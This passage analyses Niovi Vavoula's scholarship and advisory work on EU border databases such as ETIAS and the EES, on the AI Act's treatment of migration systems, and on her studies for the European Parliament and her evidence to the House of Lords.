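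The proposal for database matches would be easy to adopt, but the one for profiles is harder because Karaiskou and Vavoula accept that officials may keep the risk indicators secret, and a hit is difficult to explain without them. If officials tell Ana only that people in similar circumstances often overstay, she still cannot say why she is different, but telling her which circumstances would reveal part of the rule. The Court's distinction between the administrative stage and the court stage partly resolves this, since a judge can see everything. Much then depends on how widely governments interpret "State security", which Karaiskou and Vavoula would limit to matters such as suspected terrorism. In her 2025 post, Vavoula acknowledges that the Court has not yet defined the term.

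### The AI Act, from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In an article on AI at Schengen borders that year, Vavoula argued that the growing collection of facial images foreshadowed facial recognition, as she and Karaiskou later recalled. The Act became law in 2024, and Vavoula assessed it that December in *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), also on Verfassungsblog.

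Vavoula does not oppose all AI in this field and writes that it can speed up decisions, make them more consistent and perhaps reduce discrimination. In 2025 she added that it could reveal existing biases in a system where officials have wide discretion. She criticises the Act for giving migrants weaker protection than other people, although its preamble refers to their vulnerability. She cites this passage as Recital 39, its number in the 2021 draft, but it is Recital 60 in the enacted law.

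The Act lists four types of AI system used in migration as high-risk: lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, and systems that detect or identify people. These systems are allowed if they meet requirements such as risk management, good data and human oversight.

Vavoula argues that the EU should have banned emotion recognition, including lie detectors that claim to read faces or voices. She says emotions vary between cultures and facial expressions do not reliably reveal inner states. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not ban it at borders. For example, the European Commission classes as high-risk a system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour during an interview and gives the border guard a credibility indicator.

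Recital 60 limits the classification to uses that other laws permit, so the Act does not itself authorise lie detectors. One could also argue that a tool that does not work will fail the Act's accuracy requirements. But providers of border systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor, so this protection is weak where the underlying science is in doubt. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expanded the Act's list of prohibited practices to include AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but did not add emotion recognition at borders.

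Her second objection concerns software that forecasts migration, which the European Parliament tried and failed to have listed as high-risk. Vavoula grants that forecasts can help states prepare reception centres, but fears that governments will also use them to stop people from arriving, for instance through pushbacks. She is right that the enacted list does not cover forecasting. The Commission explains that purely aggregate predictions do not assess an identifiable person. According to Recital 60, states must not use AI to evade their duties to refugees, but a recital does not impose the testing and documentation that a high-risk classification would.

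The same Commission examples are more helpful on profiling. In one, AI calculates overstay rates by route and season, and ordinary software then applies them to named travellers. The Commission considers the combination high-risk, but not either part by itself. ETIAS might use AI in the statistical repository in a similar way.

Vavoula's third objection is that providers may decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Parliament had wanted them to submit a reasoned notification to an authority, but the final text omits this. Vavoula thought most AI systems in the field would probably avoid high-risk classification this way. This looks too pessimistic for the tools she has criticised most. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, and the Commission also denies it to tools that judge whether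 an asylum seeker's story is credible. The Commission does allow it for translating interviews and perhaps for extracting someone's travel route from their phone. These tasks can still cause harm, since a mistranslation can make an honest applicant appear inconsistent.

Vavoula also objects to an exception to human oversight. Two people must normally confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement at borders as disproportionate. Legislators referred to the "specificities" of the field without explaining them. She is also concerned that police could use the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition against migrants, because states often treat immigration offences as crimes. The enacted exception for suspects is narrower than her account suggests, since it covers only listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least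 four years, and irregular entry is not among them. Her point that police could justify surveillance at sea as a search for trafficking victims is harder to dismiss.

### Registration and deadlines after the 2026 amendment

The Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. But under Article 49, border and police systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Vavoula's fourth objection is to this secrecy, and she adds that the closed entries omit training data and the summary of the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Annex VIII, which lists the required information, largely confirms this, although the omitted field is a short description of the system's data and operating logic, not specifically its training data. The risk that people could exploit such details might justify keeping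 them from the public, but it is a poor reason to leave an impact assessment out of a register that only officials can read.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act. Vavoula criticised the proposal the following month because it would have removed the duty to register systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk category. The final *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm COBALT, keeps the duty on the grounds that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It only shortens the entry, to reduce costs.

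This is a limited gain for border systems, because exempted systems also go into the closed section and their providers do not have to enter which exemption they rely on. Providers must document their reasoning, but an authority sees it only on request.

Her last objection is to how long the EU's own databases have to comply. Under Article 111, AI components of the large-scale IT systems have until 31 December 2030 if they are on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. Vavoula found a phased deadline understandable, though, since the EU was still linking the databases. The enacted rule is also stricter than the 2021 proposal, which would have exempted such components unless a later change in the law significantly altered them.

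She was particularly concerned about the statistical repository, which she called a potential "regulatory black site". Its data are anonymised, so data-protection law does not apply, and the AI Act might not apply either until the end of 2030. This gap covers only the production of the statistics. Once ETIAS uses them by comparing a screening rule with Ana's application, it is processing personal data, and the data-protection authorities can investigate.

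The amendment kept the 2030 deadline but postponed the requirements for other high-risk uses at borders from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not in place on time. Because only the other systems' deadline moved, the databases now have about three years longer to comply than those systems, down from more than four.

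The repeated delays to ETIAS may matter more. Only AI components supplied or put into service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply, so if the launch is delayed long enough, ETIAS could lose the grace period that Vavoula criticised, unless the EU extends the 2027 deadline too.

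## Expert work for EU institutions, parliaments and civil society

Vavoula has written studies for the European Parliament, worked on projects for the European Commission and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and given evidence to the UK Parliament. She also works with organisations that campaign against EU migration databases, and in 2024 she signed one of their statements.

### How a study reaches the Parliament

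EU laws on borders and policing normally begin with a Commission proposal. For the laws discussed here, the Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) examines the proposal, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts a report with amendments. Committee members can ask the Parliament's research departments for a study, and those departments often hire academics to write it. The Parliament then votes on the amended text and has to agree a final version with the Council.

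Vavoula finished her 2020 study of police data before the Commission had proposed a new law, but her 2021 study of Europol appeared about five months after the relevant proposal. The Parliament issues such studies as non-binding background material for members and staff, with a notice that the author alone is responsible for the opinions. They are useful because they give a rapporteur legal arguments for an amendment.

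### Two studies of ETIAS

LIBE commissioned the earlier of the two, *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)* (Vavoula, Alegre and Jeandesboz, 2017), while the ETIAS proposal was still under negotiation. It examined the system's implications for border management, fundamental rights and data protection. The Parliament also sought advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA's opinion, *The impact on fundamental rights of the proposed Regulation* (2017), covered police and Europol access to ETIAS data as well. ETIAS became law in September 2018. Vavoula remained sceptical of its premise, and wrote a year later that the system would "allegedly" fill an information gap about visa-free travellers.

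By then the Commission had proposed two more regulations, in January 2019, to connect ETIAS to the other databases. It had not published an impact assessment, which analyses a proposal's likely effects, for either of them or for ETIAS itself. The new proposals also opened a criminal-records index to border officials, a step nobody had assessed, although the Commission could argue that the proposals were technical because the ETIAS Regulation already required such connections. Because the Commission had provided no impact assessment, LIBE asked the Parliament's research service for a substitute assessment in October 2019.

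The research service gave the work to Vavoula, who completed it that December. She worked mainly from documents and interviewed experts from the Commission, FRA, eu-LISA and the European Data Protection Supervisor. *The European Commission package of ETIAS consequential amendments* (Vavoula, 2019) considered whether the package extended the purpose of ECRIS-TCN and how automated comparison with the other databases would affect privacy.

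Vavoula concluded that the package extended the purpose of ECRIS-TCN, and that this seriously interfered with private life and data protection. The EU usually opens immigration databases to the police, but here it opened a criminal-justice tool to border officials. She warned that the decision might set a precedent for other immigration systems.

She also doubted that ETIAS needed the index, because the SIS already contains alerts on convicted people whom a state wants to keep out. These alerts are compulsory for terrorist convictions, so the two systems would overlap completely. For other crimes, each state decides case by case whether to issue one. If Portugal had convicted an applicant of drug trafficking but decided that an entry ban would be disproportionate, ECRIS-TCN would produce a hit and the SIS would not. The officials handling the application would then have to decide how much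 weight to give the conviction.

The Commission could reply that the index adds something in exactly these cases. As Vavoula noted, the United States checks criminal records for its equivalent of ETIAS, although Australia does not. She objected that no public evidence showed the SIS alerts to be inadequate. That is a fair point against a proposal without an impact assessment, but she also acknowledged that too little was known about national practice to measure the overlap for crimes other than terrorism.

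Vavoula's findings on automated comparison were more mixed. The package did not require the other databases to collect any more data on applicants. She considered it proportionate to give the ETIAS Central Unit temporary access to records to verify hits, and to give national units read-only access. She was concerned about errors in the records, since each additional database increases the chance of a false hit. Some states had entered SIS alerts on doubtful legal grounds for "discreet checks", in which officers gather information about a person without telling them. VIS seemed largely irrelevant, since it covered people who need visas and ETIAS covers people who do not. The main exception was dual nationals, although a planned extension of VIS to residence permits would make it more useful.

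Her recommendations were mostly modest. She advised that if lawmakers did open ECRIS-TCN to ETIAS, they should keep the Commission's plan to flag the relevant convictions, and eu-LISA should circulate usage statistics so that others could judge whether the extension had been necessary. She recommended excluding dual nationals with EU citizenship from searches because they have free-movement rights. She found no sufficient reason to copy extra details about children and family members from ETIAS into the EES. She also recommended telling refused applicants which database had produced the hit, as far as that database's secrecy rules allowed.

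### What the Parliament did with the advice

According to a summary reproduced on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the report LIBE adopted under its rapporteur Jeroen Lenaers considered that certain articles needed improvement "following the recommendations of the substitute impact assessment". The committee made the same acknowledgement in its report on the companion proposal. This shows that the committee used Vavoula's work, though not which amendments came from it.

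The committee did not act on her main doubt. It recommended letting the ETIAS Central Unit use ECRIS-TCN data to assess security risks thoroughly, according to Parltrack's summary of the vote. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2021. The Council of the EU's *ETIAS consequential amendments* (2021) states that the Council should be able to approve the Parliament's wording, which would then become law. The final legislation therefore allows the use of criminal records, which Vavoula had questioned.

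Her recommendation on refusals had only partial success: in 2026 she and Karaiskou were still asking officials to name the database behind a hit.

### Police data and Europol

In *Police Information Exchange*, Vavoula (2020) advised the European Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE) on the future of the Prüm framework and the 2004 Advance Passenger Information (API) Directive. The Prüm framework, which began as a 2005 treaty between seven states, lets police forces search one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records. An officer with a fingerprint from a crime scene first learns only whether another country has a match, and then asks for the person's details. The API Directive covers the passport and flight details that airlines send to border authorities.

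The Commission's own study on Prüm, by the consultancy Deloitte, proposed improvements in six areas, including faster follow-up after a match, new categories of data and links to other information systems. eucrim's *Debate on Broadening Prüm Data Exchange Network* describes Vavoula's study as the more critical of the two. That December, she published a separate article about the drawbacks of police facial recognition across the EU, one of the disputed ideas.

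In November 2023 the Parliament and Council agreed on a successor, Prüm II. EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes political agreement on automated data exchange for police co-operation* (2023) lists a new index of police records, a 48-hour limit for following up a confirmed biometric match, and a place for Europol in the network. All three fall within areas Deloitte had identified for improvement. This suggests that the Commission's study influenced the law's direction more than the Parliament's did, as might be expected, since the Commission writes the first draft.

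*Strengthening Europol's mandate* (Vavoula and Mitsilegas, 2021) examined a December 2020 proposal to give Europol more powers. It explained the existing law, assessed the proposal in nine thematic blocks and made policy recommendations. One block covered a power for Europol to request an investigation into a crime affecting a common interest covered by EU policy. Others covered cooperation with the European Public Prosecutor's Office, data protection and parliamentary scrutiny of Europol. In a July 2021 blog post, Vavoula and Mitsilegas (2021) summarised their conclusion that the proposal as it stood would "radically transform the nature and powers of Europol".

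According to Wahl's *Study Assesses Europol Reform Proposal*, the study was meant to help LIBE prepare its report. Parltrack records that the Parliament eventually approved the reform by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions. The large majority suggests limited concern in the chamber about Europol's new powers, but the vote alone cannot show how many of the study's recommendations reached the final text.

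### Consultancies and ethics boards

Vavoula has also contributed to many studies led by others. Queen Mary University of London's page *Dr Niovi Vavoula* lists work for the Commission on minimum criminal penalties, for which she and Mitsilegas covered Greece, and on a fundamental-rights review of EU data collection. In 2018 and 2019 she was the British rapporteur for the Commission's evaluation of the directive on air passengers' booking data. She had already publicly criticised that directive in a 2016 blog post, *I Travel, therefore, I Am A Suspect*.

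From July 2020 to June 2021 she was an expert on a study supporting an impact assessment for a revision of the API Directive, while also advising the Parliament on the same subject. This overlap is probably hard to avoid in a small field, and it gives the expert a close view of how a proposal develops, but it also means that the Parliament's outside advice is not always independent of the work behind the proposal.

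She first worked for FRA in 2012, helping Mitsilegas and Guild evaluate how three of the agency's reports on asylum and border control had affected national law and policy. In January 2020 she worked with the agency on revising an EU handbook on migration and asylum. Since September 2022 she and Teresa Quintel have been drafting material to explain the large-scale IT systems and their interoperability, which is more public information than policy advice.

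In 2021 Vavoula joined the ethical and legal advisory board of D4FLY, which worked on detecting forged documents and false identities "on the fly". That year she also joined the external ethics board of ARESIBO, which used augmented reality to give border guards a fuller picture of their surroundings. Both were border-technology projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time.

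Boards like this advise researchers while a technology is still in development. They typically look at whether trial volunteers have given proper consent, how the project stores facial images or fingerprints, and how someone might misuse the results. Their advice can change a design early, when changes are easier to make, but they do not decide whether a border force later buys the product. A project can also gain credibility from having a well-known critic on its board, even if it takes little of her advice.

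### Commissioned analysis and campaigning

The refugee council ECRE commissioned Vavoula's study of the Eurodac reform. She has also worked on two projects with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels. One was about cross-border access to electronic evidence, and the other, with Mitsilegas and two CEPS researchers, was about regulating the online environment in the EU and Britain. She is also affiliated with Statewatch and writes short analyses for it.

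Even when the client is an NGO, Vavoula's commissioned work answers the client's question provision by provision, including where the answer favours the proposal. In the ECRE study, for example, she welcomed some of the Commission's changes. Her opinion pieces are less balanced. *The latest personal data grab*, which she wrote with Elspeth Guild for openDemocracy in September 2020, has a subheading that calls ETIAS "unnecessary and disproportionate". Nine months earlier she had told the Parliament that several of the access rules connecting ETIAS to other databases were proportionate. One can reject a system and still approve of some of its rules, but someone who read only the opinion piece would not expect her to have approved of any.

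Campaigners can also use a commissioned study selectively. Statewatch's *EU expansion of the permission to travel system a serious interference* publicised the substitute impact assessment with a headline taken from its most critical finding, added emphasis to the text and pointed readers to Statewatch's own report on ETIAS. The quotation was accurate but concerned the criminal-records check, not the whole package.

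Vavoula's clearest act of campaigning was signing a statement by #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition formed in February 2023 to seek protection for migrants and racialised people in the AI Act. The coalition issued the statement after the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. She was one of three individuals who signed it, alongside Amnesty International, Privacy International, Statewatch and other organisations.

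EDRi's statement, *A dangerous precedent*, accuses lawmakers of creating a separate and weaker legal regime for police, migration and security authorities. It criticises them for refusing to ban discriminatory risk assessment in migration, forecasts used to facilitate pushbacks, and emotion recognition at borders. It objects to the secret register entries, the long deadline for the EU databases and the exemption for national security. It also complains that European companies may still export systems that the EU bans at home, a point less prominent in Vavoula's own writing on the Act.

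The coalition wanted public bodies to document and respond to harm caused by AI in migration and policing. It urged civil society to resist further surveillance laws, and everyone to reconsider spending on technologies that "punish, target and harm people". These demands are much broader than the amendments Vavoula proposes in her studies. The coalition's statement is also less exact. The coalition said the high-risk list omits biometric identification, although the Act lists systems that identify people in migration. It also condemned the 2030 deadline without qualification, whereas Vavoula wrote nine months later that a phased deadline was understandable.

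### Evidence to the House of Lords

On 14 October 2025, two days after the EES began operating, Vavoula gave evidence by invitation to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee. The other witnesses were the travel journalist Simon Calder and Simon Lejeune, who is responsible for safety and stations at Eurostar. The official transcript is *Electronic border management systems* (2025).

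Calder had just tested the kiosks at Prague airport. Registration took him two minutes and 26 seconds, partly because the machine required fingerprints from both hands. At St Pancras in London, French officers take prints from four fingers of the right hand, and Lejeune had seen them finish in 50 seconds. Vavoula told the committee that the Czech practice was "a clear violation of the rules". Legislators had dropped ten fingerprints to shorten queues. When the chair suggested that four might be a minimum, she replied that the EES Regulation fixes the number, while the rules on questioning travellers leave states more freedom.

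Much of her evidence was practical legal advice. She explained that the EES keeps a traveller's data for three years after the last exit, so the period restarts with every trip. Dual British and EU nationals can enter the EU on one passport and return to Britain on the other, and she said that any guidance to carriers against this would contradict free-movement law. She also noted that Britain had lost access to Eurodac and the SIS after Brexit. Any new data exchange would depend on the Commission continuing to recognise British data protection as adequate, and she thought an exception for immigration data in British law could cause difficulty.

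The committee then asked whether ETIAS would follow smoothly. Calder had few concerns if the EES worked. Vavoula was "a little more pessimistic about how smooth travelling will be" once both systems were running. ETIAS relies on several other databases working at the same time, and she expected glitches and differences between countries for some months. Noakes (2025), in *Cyber expert flags EU visa waiver data worries*, reported that she was "pessimistic" about the launch, which is stronger than what she said.

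Her more serious warning was that incomplete EES records could produce misleading risk profiles in ETIAS. If an officer registers a visitor's arrival but not her departure, for instance, the visitor may look like an overstayer. Vavoula said the authorities should not use EES data for some months, and should evaluate its quality before passing it to ETIAS. The chair said members were "clearly somewhat shocked" and asked her for a written note. One of her examples was weak. She cited Calder's three trial runs in Prague as three false exit records, but he had already told the committee he did not think the system had registered him.

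At the time, the EU still planned to launch ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* notes that ETIAS cannot start until the EES is fully operational. Vavoula was right to emphasise that dependence, although she had predicted a difficult start rather than an indefinite delay. The postponement leaves time for the evaluation she recommended, but the EES will keep collecting the incomplete records she warned about until every country carries out full biometric checks.
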